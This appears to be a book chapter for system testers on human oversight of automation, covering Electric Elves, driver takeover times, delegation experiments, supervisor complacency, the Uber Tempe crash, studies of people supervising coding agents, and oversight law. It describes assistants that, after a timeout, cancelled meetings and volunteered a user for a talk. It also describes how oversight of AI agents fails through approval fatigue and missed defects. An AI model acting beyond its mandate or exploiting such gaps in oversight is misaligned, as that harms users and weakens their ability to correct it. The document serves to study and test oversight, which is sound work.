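A machine that asks for a decision may get no answer. Scerri and his co-authors ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and found presenters for their research group. Each assistant learned from its user's past choices when to decide by itself and when to ask. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers added a time limit of five minutes, after which the assistant decided by itself. This helped, but it also led to some spectacular mistakes:

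- One assistant wrongly cancelled its user's meeting with the division director.
- Another reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the whole group's weekly meeting.
- A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.
- A fourth reached the limit and volunteered its user for a talk that he didn't want to give.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that the assistant should plan a sequence of transfers of control instead of a single one. For example, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the assistant act". The expected value of a plan depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the human is likely to reply, and how much the delay harms everyone else. The plan may also extend the deadline, for example by postponing the meeting, though this has its own disadvantages.

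Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 points, the machine's is worth 7, and each minute of delay loses 1 point. If the human takes five minutes on average to reply, waiting is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the machine should act at once and get 7. If the average is two minutes, waiting is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the machine should wait. The break-even point is three minutes, the difference in quality divided by the points lost per minute.

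One might expect a compromise to do better, such as waiting for a few minutes and then acting. Let *m* be the mean reply time, and suppose a reply is equally likely in every minute that the human has not yet answered. Asking, waiting up to *T* minutes and then acting is worth

10 − *m* + (*m* − 3)*e*^(−*T*/*m*),

where *e*^(−*T*/*m*) is the chance that no reply has come by time *T*. With a mean of five minutes, this falls steadily from 7 towards 5 as *T* grows, so any waiting is a mistake. With a mean of two minutes it rises steadily from 7 towards 8, so the machine should never give up. Scerri and colleagues prove the general version. If costs don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, a machine that was right to hand over the decision should leave it with the human indefinitely.

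A time limit is useful when the human's silence is evidence that she may not reply. Suppose she is at her desk nine times out of ten and then replies in two minutes on average, but is otherwise away and never replies. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that she is away. The best plan is to wait about three minutes for a reply and then act, which is worth 7.4 points, compared with 7 for acting at once. Waiting indefinitely would be disastrous. A time limit is also useful when each further minute of delay does more harm than the last, as it does once people have gathered in a room. In general, it makes sense to take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the expected gain from the human's better judgement.

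Postponing the deadline also helps only under some conditions. In this model, it sets back the time from which the harm of waiting is calculated, which has no benefit if every minute of waiting does the same harm. If the harm per minute grows, postponing helps most when the human is moderately likely to reply, because extra time makes little difference if the human is about to answer or won't answer at all.

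The model also explains why the five-minute rule failed. The rule works well when the assistant decides about as well as its user, but very poorly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much. Reply times also varied widely, from about five minutes for a user at a workstation to an hour for one with a handheld organiser. The designers replaced the fixed limit with a planner that weighed these quantities in each situation, and let users forbid particular actions. The group used Electric Elves for more than six months, and Scerri and colleagues report that the new planner consistently made sensible choices. However, the designers were assessing their own system, which their colleagues used in an office where a bad decision wasted an hour of somebody's time.

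The main lesson for testers is that they can measure quantities the planner's designers have to assume, such as how long operators take to reply. If the designers assumed a mean of two minutes and operators under load average five minutes, the machine in the worked case will wait when it should act.

### The time it takes to take control back

In a moving vehicle, an answer is not enough. The operator has to notice the request, rebuild a picture of the situation, decide what to do and act, all before the vehicle reaches the hazard. Reacquisition is feasible only if

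notice + rebuild + decide + act < time to the hazard.

Suppose a self-driving car warns its driver seven seconds before its lane ends. The driver needs one second to notice the warning, three to look around, one to decide and one to change lanes, which leaves one second to spare. A driver who is holding a phone and needs 1.3 seconds more won't change lanes in time. A driver whose attention has drifted while watching the car drive may need even longer to understand the situation.

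*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the main collection of evidence, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request, or from the critical event itself, to the driver's first intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and nearly 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

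The spread describes differences between experiments, so it doesn't measure how much individual drivers vary. Much of it reflects how much time drivers had to take over. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, people braked for a red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no reason to hurry. An earlier review that they summarise found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for warnings of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, so drivers used between 38% and 51% of the available time on average. 2.72 seconds is therefore not a fixed human limit, and designing the warning around it would be a mistake.

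Comparisons within the same study give better evidence of causes, because the other conditions stay the same:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

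The last row is a concern for the 92 of 129 studies that tested the same drivers repeatedly. A real driver may meet the first emergency after months of uneventful travel, without such practice. Age made no clear difference within studies, even those comparing people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time partly reflects motivation, and that older drivers may take over promptly out of caution.

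Studies disagree about how surrounding traffic affects takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found that it lengthened them by about half a second, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter times. Traffic gives drivers more to look at but also more reason to hurry, so the net effect may depend on the scenario.

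Averages also leave out drivers who never respond, and these drivers matter most for safety. If 19 drivers take over in 2.7 seconds and the twentieth never responds, a study may report a mean of 2.7 seconds because the twentieth has no time to include. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this omission and say that their results can't establish a safe warning time. Longer mean times went with a wider spread among drivers (a correlation of 0.82), but crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Only five of the studies used a real car.

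These studies measure the time to a driver's first input, which doesn't show whether the takeover was safe. A driver can brake quickly without first checking the mirror. In some experiments, drivers given little warning braked and steered quickly but dangerously. Testers should therefore keep recording until the vehicle is stable, and note how close it came to other vehicles as well as the takeover time. Zhang and colleagues recommend putting less effort into new kinds of alarm and more into giving drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors.

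### When people delegate and when they take control back

In driving experiments, the machine usually requires the transfer of control, whereas people working with AI assistants can usually choose how much to delegate. Recent experiments suggest that many prefer help they can check to an AI that acts alone. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 participants at an Italian technical university to judge answers to questions about short videos. After each of seven answers, participants rated their trust and chose how they would handle a similar task in future. Of the 392 choices, 58.7% were to use the AI and check its output, 29.1% were to reject it and 12.2% were to delegate fully.

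Trust influenced these choices but didn't fully determine them. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But at the highest trust rating, participants delegated fully in only 27 of 64 cases. Chiatti and colleagues measured intentions, and participants faced no consequences for choosing badly. People with a deadline may check less than they say they would.

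In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) observed people's actual choices and their results. They had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An adviser proposed a move that the player could change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players could decline help on any turn.

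| Form of help | Share who would choose it again | Change in group score |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% wanted no help. Scores are fractions of the greatest possible gain, and the baseline is the average of 0.537 that groups of unaided people scored in an earlier study. Zhu and colleagues conclude that players weakened good proposals from the adviser and the coach, and that the delegate did better because it bypassed the players.

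The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The delegate's gain was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033) but not after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). The model also took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, so players with the adviser or the coach had less time to think, which may explain some of the delegate's advantage. A delegate without a veto is also easier to recommend in a game with chips than in a cockpit, where the harm from its rare errors could far outweigh its average gain.

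People's beliefs about the machine's accuracy also affect what they delegate, and they carry those beliefs from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) ran 7,200 trials with 240 people, who checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images. The researchers scripted the supposed AI's outputs to fix its accuracy in each task. On each trial, participants either accepted its output or acted independently. They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. For example, if the evidence justified raising an estimate of the AI's accuracy from 60% to 80%, a typical participant would have raised it to about 70%.

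Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the grammar task expecting 90% accuracy instead of 60% would start planning a trip with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher, although skill at grammar is weak evidence of skill at travel planning. Belief in the AI's accuracy was the main predictor of delegation. The role of self-confidence is unclear, because the abstract reports that confident people relied on the AI less than others with the same belief about its accuracy, but the introduction reports no such effect. If operators always see the machine's best task first, they may delegate more on later tasks than its accuracy on those tasks warrants, so the order should vary between operators.

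Even an operator with accurate beliefs can delegate only on the basis of what she can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. In the model, a person compares her own expected performance with the machine's across all the cases that look alike to her, and hands over the whole category or none of it. Suppose half of an assistant's bookings are for business trips and half for holidays. The user gets 80% of business trips right and 60% of holidays. Machine A gets 75% of each right. Machine B gets 40% of business trips right and 90% of holidays.

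Machine A is better alone, getting 75% right against machine B's 65%. But the user would book business trips herself with either machine and delegate only the holidays, so the team gets 77.5% right with machine A and 85% with machine B. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best delegate and the best stand-alone machine can be arbitrarily large. Their simulations suggest that a designer can often get a good delegate, though not always the best one, by repeatedly retraining the machine on the cases users actually hand over. The result assumes that users know the averages for each category. The participants in the belief experiment updated only half as far as they should have, so they would take a while to learn them.

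None of these experiments followed a person who delegated a task, noticed a problem halfway through and took the task back. Chiatti and colleagues propose to fill this gap by logging, during ordinary work, how much of a task the user hands over, what the user checks afterwards, and whether and how the user recovers control. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to draft a report. The assistant inserts a wrong figure in the sixth minute, and the analyst opens the source and corrects the figure in the fourteenth. The log would show this eight-minute delay, which is not visible in the finished report. Chiatti and colleagues have not yet tried the method, and a log can record that the analyst opened the source but not whether she read it.

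## Supervising a machine that does most of the work

Supervision means watching a machine that acts by itself and stepping in when needed, as an analyst does when she checks a draft her AI assistant wrote. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation, divided the job into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. He had robots and industrial plants in mind, but *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a qualitative study of experienced software developers, uses his framework as its starting point for examining the supervision of AI coding agents.

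Monitoring failures are hard to see because an operator who has stopped paying attention looks much like an attentive one until the machine goes wrong. Porter and colleagues describe performance as a plateau that drops steeply when workload is very low or very high. They write that in both drops, a human is technically present but has no meaningful control.

### Too busy to watch, or too idle

An overloaded operator drops some tasks, and watching a machine that seems to be working is an easy one to drop. Or she keeps watching but checks each machine too rarely. Suppose she has 12 displays and looks at a new one every ten seconds, so she returns to each display every two minutes. If a fault leaves her 40 seconds to act, she will see it in time in only a third of cases. Porter and colleagues warn that operational tests often use fairly quiet scenarios, which don't reveal this limit. They also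 point out that it does no harm to stop watching if the machine keeps working correctly. A buyer may even want the machine for the times when the operator is too busy to watch it.

The classic evidence on idle operators comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps and responded whenever it made a double step. Their detection rate fell by about ten percentage points after the first half-hour and stayed low.

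Lisanne Bainbridge built on such findings in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process plants and cockpits. She argued that if even a motivated person can't watch an uneventful display for more than about half an hour, nobody can monitor for rare faults, so designers have to give that job to an automatic alarm. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators take over only when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than routine work, but automation has removed the routine work that kept their skills fresh. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training.

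Experiments on complacency suggest that giving an operator a second job to fill the time doesn't improve monitoring. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it rose and fell. People whose only job was to watch the gauges caught most of the missed faults under either pattern. Faults were frequent in these sessions, so this last result doesn't contradict Mackworth's.

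Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. But Neville Moray, another researcher on monitoring, argued that a sensible operator will look less often at a reliable instrument and so will sometimes miss its rare failure. A tester therefore can't call an operator complacent just for missing a fault, and has to show that the operator looked at the instrument less often than its record and the consequences of a miss justified.

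Complacency also takes time to develop, so a short trial with new operators is unlikely to reveal it. Porter and colleagues therefore want units to have a long familiarisation period before formal testing.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Designers often hope that one person will supervise several machines, and roboticists have a simple estimate of how many, called fan-out. Suppose a machine can work unattended for *N* seconds (its neglect time) and then needs *I* seconds of the operator's attention (its interaction time). While that machine works, the operator has time to attend to *N*/*I* others. Adding the machine itself gives

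fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1.

With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, one operator can handle 120/20 + 1 = 7 machines. But an operator who turns to a new machine first has to work out what it has been doing. If this takes ten seconds, during which the machine waits, each visit takes 30 seconds and the operator can handle only 120/30 + 1 = 5 machines.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

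- All the machines need the same amount of attention, at regular intervals.
- Trouble with one machine doesn't cause trouble with another.
- The operator never rests, makes a mistake or does anything else.
- The operator knows when each machine needs attention.

Relaxing only the first assumption means letting both times vary at random. If they follow exponential distributions with the same averages of 120 and 20 seconds, each of the seven machines waits an average of 32 seconds for the operator each time it needs help, according to queueing theory. The operator is still idle for almost a fifth of the time, because requests sometimes bunch together and overload the operator, and sometimes don't come at all.

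The last assumption matters more for safety. Fan-out measures how many machines a person can serve when the machines ask for help, not how many the person can watch for faults that the machines don't report. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) simulated one operator controlling several drones and added waiting times, including the time before the operator notices that a drone needs help. Their estimates of how many drones a person could control fell by up to 67%, mainly because of delays in noticing.

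A field study from DARPA's OFFSET programme seems at first to contradict these small numbers. OFFSET developed swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots for use in cities and tested them at US Army training sites. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker reported on the final exercise in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* One team's commander directed a swarm of more than 100 robots while sensors collected data for estimating the commander's workload. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions, and Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

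The commander ordered a tactic, such as surrounding a building, rather than attending to 100 robots in turn. Software assigned robots to the tactic and steered them. The *N* and *I* in the formula then apply to a group of robots, so an operator with a fan-out of five who commands groups of 20 controls 100 robots. The study is good evidence that one person can direct a swarm this way. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because a swarm can complete its mission even if its commander overlooks many individual failures, and because the commander came from the team that fielded the system.

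### The crash in Tempe

Supervision can also fail with one person and one machine. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator sat in the driver's seat and could have overridden the software at once by steering or braking.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had programmed it to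 wait one second before any emergency response because false alarms had caused needless hard braking. The car sounded an alert and began to slow with 0.2 seconds left, while even attentive drivers in takeover experiments needed well over two seconds on average to take control.

The alert came too late to help any operator, but the investigators found that one who was watching the road would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down, where her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before impact. She had driven the same route dozens of times with the same car in automated mode.

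The Board gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. A check of the controls would have shown that the operator could stop the car at any moment. Uber would have had to watch how operators behaved after weeks of uneventful driving to find out whether she would, and it could have used its existing recordings to do so.

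### How people supervise AI agents

Coding agents have given researchers a new source of data on supervision. These programs use a language model to edit files and run commands until they complete a programming task. An agent's developer sees far more of this work than anyone else, but when it reports on that work, it is describing its own product.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a self-reported study of Claude Code, an agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each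 step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The figures can also be read less favourably. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of turns means fewer interruptions per action than new users make. The Decoder, a trade publication, summarised the same data by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Selection may also explain part of the difference. The study tracked users who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was working with the agent several times a day and may have differed from the average newcomer from the start.

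Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because the agent made fewer mistakes or because people caught a smaller share of them. The success rate alone can't rule out the second explanation, since Anthropic doesn't report how many errors its staff missed.

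The same problem affects the approval rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accept 93% of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. But a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A tester needs to know how many harmful requests people accept, which the overall rate doesn't show.

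The amount of work per instruction is a better guide to how hard supervision is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, reports that each user message led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions, contains 2 million actions and 229,000 user prompts, or roughly nine actions per prompt. The number of actions per human-written prompt may be higher, because *RealSWE* (2026) examined opening prompts from an earlier version of the dataset and found that tools or agents had produced more than half of them. The developers in SWE-chat also chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be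 typical.

Approvals and interruptions are only part of the supervisor's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers begin to exercise oversight when they configure the agent and plan the task, improvising their practices as they go. A developer who denies an agent access to a production database may need to interrupt it less often.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is an independent survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of these users, 57% said that they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code and 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance. Approving actions without close review is a serious gap in supervision, because an agent that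 deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful about approving actions either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more freely, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so it can't measure how many harmful actions they let through. Half of the respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

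*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured what supervisors miss. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done.

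| Hidden defects | Found and fixed |
|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 |
| Second round, after feedback | 18 of 35 |
| Task straight after a visible failure | 12 of 24 |
| One correct task in between | 1 of 11 |

The last two rows suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but that a single success undoes the effect. This rests on very few cases, since only six people contributed to the bottom row. There is almost no difference between all the hidden defects that came before a visible failure and all those that came after (39% and 40%).

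The evidence on confidence is stronger. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it. Successful supervisors also spent a larger share of the time without typing, perhaps because they were reading. Measuring engagement by logged activity would therefore have wrongly ranked them as less engaged.

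Real supervisors probably do worse than these participants on defects of similar difficulty. Two-thirds of the solutions in the experiment began with a fault, and Mackworth's and Parasuraman's results suggest that people look less carefully when faults are rare. But developers at work know their own code and may have colleagues who also check it.

Experience with agents didn't help people find hidden defects, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in sessions that ran into trouble, where experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. That comparison is partly circular, because a language model rated each user's expertise from the transcript and counted correcting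 the agent as one sign of it. Still, both studies give testers a reason to record operators' knowledge of the task as well as how long they have used the machine.

### What the law requires of human oversight

Lawmakers and defence officials have relied on supervisors for some time. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued on 25 January 2023, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each attack. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators, and a readily understandable interface that shows the system's status and gives operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

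Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. One exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against very fast or very numerous attacks, if an operator supervises the weapon and can stop it. The exemption is understandable, since nobody could approve each interception in time. But these attacks also leave the supervisor the least time to notice a mistake, so the exemption depends on supervision when it is especially likely to fail.

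In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditwothiness or serve as safety components in certain products. Military systems fall outside the Act. As far as is appropriate to the case, the overseer must be able to:

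- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

At least two competent people must usually confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

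These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

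Article 14 mostly lists things that the overseer must be able to do. The operator in Tempe could have done nearly all of them. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether a system counts as "effectively" overseen if it meets the list but its overseers regularly miss its errors. The duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent people from deferring too much to automated advice, and the developers who knew most about the risks of agents were not the most careful when approving actions.

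### When a supervisor is the remedy for a known defect

Developers who find a fault late sometimes propose having a person watch for it. Porter and colleagues advise treating such proposals with "extreme skepticism", because people are worst at handling interventions that are rare and urgent. They want any programme that depends on meaningful human control to show that its concept of operations provides that control.

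Uber's car illustrates their point. The engineers knew that the software braked hard for no reason, so they made it wait before braking. They relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during the delay, but had not shown that operators would do so.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations an incentive to add a person to the process even if that person achieves nothing. They cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and argues that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. *Humanwashing* is a position paper without new data, and it acknowledges that the UK's data regulator already insists that human input be meaningful. It adds that academic papers,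 suppliers and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

One objection to Porter and colleagues is that imperfect oversight is still better than none, but this holds only if adding a supervisor doesn't change which machine goes into use. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 28% of them, the share of hidden defects that participants found in the first round of the programming experiment. The errors that get through fall from 10 to 7.2, so the supervisor is worth having if the machine is going into use anyway. But if the supervisor's presence persuades a buyer to accept a machine that makes 20 errors instead of waiting for this one, 14.4 errors get through, more than the 10 this machine would make unsupervised.

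Supervisors get bored whether oversight is planned from the start or added late, but a planned role at least gives designers the chance to build an interface around what the supervisor needs to see. That is one reason to be more sceptical of late oversight. Late oversight is easier to test in one respect, because the defect is already known and testers can trigger it deliberately.

The harder problem is the amount of testing required. To be 95% confident that supervisors catch at least 90% of occurrences, testers need 29 catches in 29 independent attempts. If the defect appears once in 100 hours of work, waiting for 29 natural occurrences takes about 2,900 hours. Triggering it every hour would cut this to 29 hours, but an operator who sees a failure every hour is unlikely to be bored, and the test is meant to measure how well bored operators catch defects. Testers can instead plant one or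 two defects in each of many long, ordinary shifts with different operators, but this makes the test much more expensive than the developer's proposal probably assumed.

Porter and colleagues themselves recommend supervision for hard-to-test systems. They suggest introducing these systems the way hospitals introduce junior doctors, who start with low-risk tasks under an experienced supervisor and gain independence as they show competence. An uncrewed aircraft might at first do only reconnaissance and record what it would have attacked. This is consistent with their scepticism, because the machine starts with tasks where a missed error does little harm, and because they limit human backup during tests to tasks that a person can oversee. When a developer adds a supervisor to cover a known defect, however, the machine is usually already doing the risky task. Until tests show how often the supervisor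 catches the defect, a buyer should judge the machine on how it performs without supervision.

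## The social intelligence needed to work with an operator

How well a person supervises a machine depends partly on the machine. An operator has less to watch for if the machine reports faults in time and in terms she understands. Social intelligence here means the machine's ability to model its operator, make itself understood, and time and adjust its actions to suit her. It doesn't require feelings or a pleasant manner.

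Huang (2023) divides this social intelligence into inferring a person's state of mind, predicting their next action, and acting appropriately. In a laboratory case that Huang cites, a synthetic pilot exchanged messages with the human crew of a simulated drone but didn't anticipate what information they would need, and the team's performance suffered.

### Six abilities that testers can check separately

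In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues published ten challenges for making automation a "team player", starting from what people do for each other in joint work. Partners enter what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to keep each other informed and to give notice if they can no longer do their part. Several of the challenges overlap, and six abilities cover most of what a tester can observe. The table applies these abilities to the drone, robot and medic in the collapsed building.

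| Ability | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Showing state and intentions | The robot's display names the survivor it is going to fetch and shows enough battery for one more trip | The robot stops in a corridor, and the medic can't tell whether it is stuck, waiting or planning |
| Being predictable | The robot sets every survivor down at the same marked spot unless it announces a change | The robot picks a new spot to save ten seconds, behind the medic's back |
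| Accepting direction | The medic orders it to fetch a child first, and it reorders the rest of its trips | It fetches the child, then drops every other survivor from its list |
| Modelling what the operator knows and intends | The drone warns the medic of a gas leak that appeared after she last checked the map | It sends no warning, because the leak is on a screen she hasn't looked at |
| Choosing when to interrupt | The robot holds a routine battery notice until she has stopped a patient's bleeding | It sounds the same alert for a battery notice and a gas leak |
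| Repairing misunderstandings | She asks for "the man by the stairs", and the robot asks which stairs | It goes to the nearer stairs and reports the job done |

To test whether the robot shows its state, testers can pause a run and ask the medic what the robot is doing and why. To test whether it is predictable, they can ask the medic what it will do next, then resume the run and check the answer against what the robot does. To test whether it takes direction, they can count the orders it carries out and check how each one affected the rest of its plan.

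Klein and colleagues pointed out that the more a machine adapts to circumstances, the harder it is for its partners to predict. Between missions, a robot may learn a faster route that improves its own performance but surprises the medic. Testers should therefore repeat the prediction questions after every software update.

The decision to interrupt depends on the machine's estimate of what the operator knows. Suppose an interruption costs the medic 3 points' worth of treatment. A message is worth sending if

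*V* × *P* > 3,

where *V* is the value of the information to someone who lacks it and *P* is the chance that she lacks it. A gas-leak warning worth 50 points passes even if there is only a 20% chance that she hasn't noticed the leak, since 50 × 0.2 = 10. A reminder that three minutes remain, worth 5 points, fails at the same 20%. But if the drone wrongly puts the chance that she has missed the leak at 2%, it values the warning at 1 point and stays silent. The rule for interrupting is sound in this case, and the error lies in the model of the medic. Testers who log only the timing of messages can't tell the two faults apart.

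### Common ground

Repairing a misunderstanding means restoring common ground, which is what partners know and know that they both know. Suppose the drone's camera has recorded the collapse of the east stairs, and the medic has seen it from the street. Both know about the collapse, but neither can count on the other knowing, so the medic wastes time radioing a warning and the drone keeps planning for a medic who might use the stairs.

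Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, two psychologists of language, described in 1991 how people build common ground. What a speaker says becomes part of it only when the listener gives evidence of having understood, such as a nod, a relevant reply or the right action. How much evidence the partners need depends on their purpose. A beep may be enough when the medic tells the robot to come closer, but if she tells it to cut a beam that supports the ceiling, she will want it to repeat which beam.

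Common ground also saves effort later. In a 1986 experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person described twelve abstract figures so that a partner could put them in order. The describers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. Testers can count the words the medic and the robot exchange in the same way. If she still has to say "the narrow passage behind the fallen lift shaft" on the sixth mission, the robot isn't retaining what the two have established.

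### Scoring the machine's model of its partner

To test what the machine assumes about its operator, testers list the facts that matter at some moment in the mission and log whether the machine's model predicts that the operator knows each one. They then pause the run, ask the operator, and compare her answers with the log. The model should be scored against what she knows, so if she is unaware of a leak, predicting that she is unaware counts as correct.

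Some facts matter much more than others, so each gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The mismatch score is

*M* = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of fact *i*, and *d*ᵢ is 1 if the machine's model and the operator's answer disagree and 0 if they agree. A perfect model scores 0. In this invented case, testers compare two drones that worked with the same medic:

| Fact | Weight | Medic knows it | Drone A's model | Drone B's model |
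|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas is leaking near the treatment area | 0.5 | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| The next survivor has a crushed leg | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot's battery is low | 0.1 | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| The drone has searched the north wing | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) |
| A second ambulance has arrived | 0.1 | No | No | No |
| **Mismatch score** | | | **0.5** | **0.2** |

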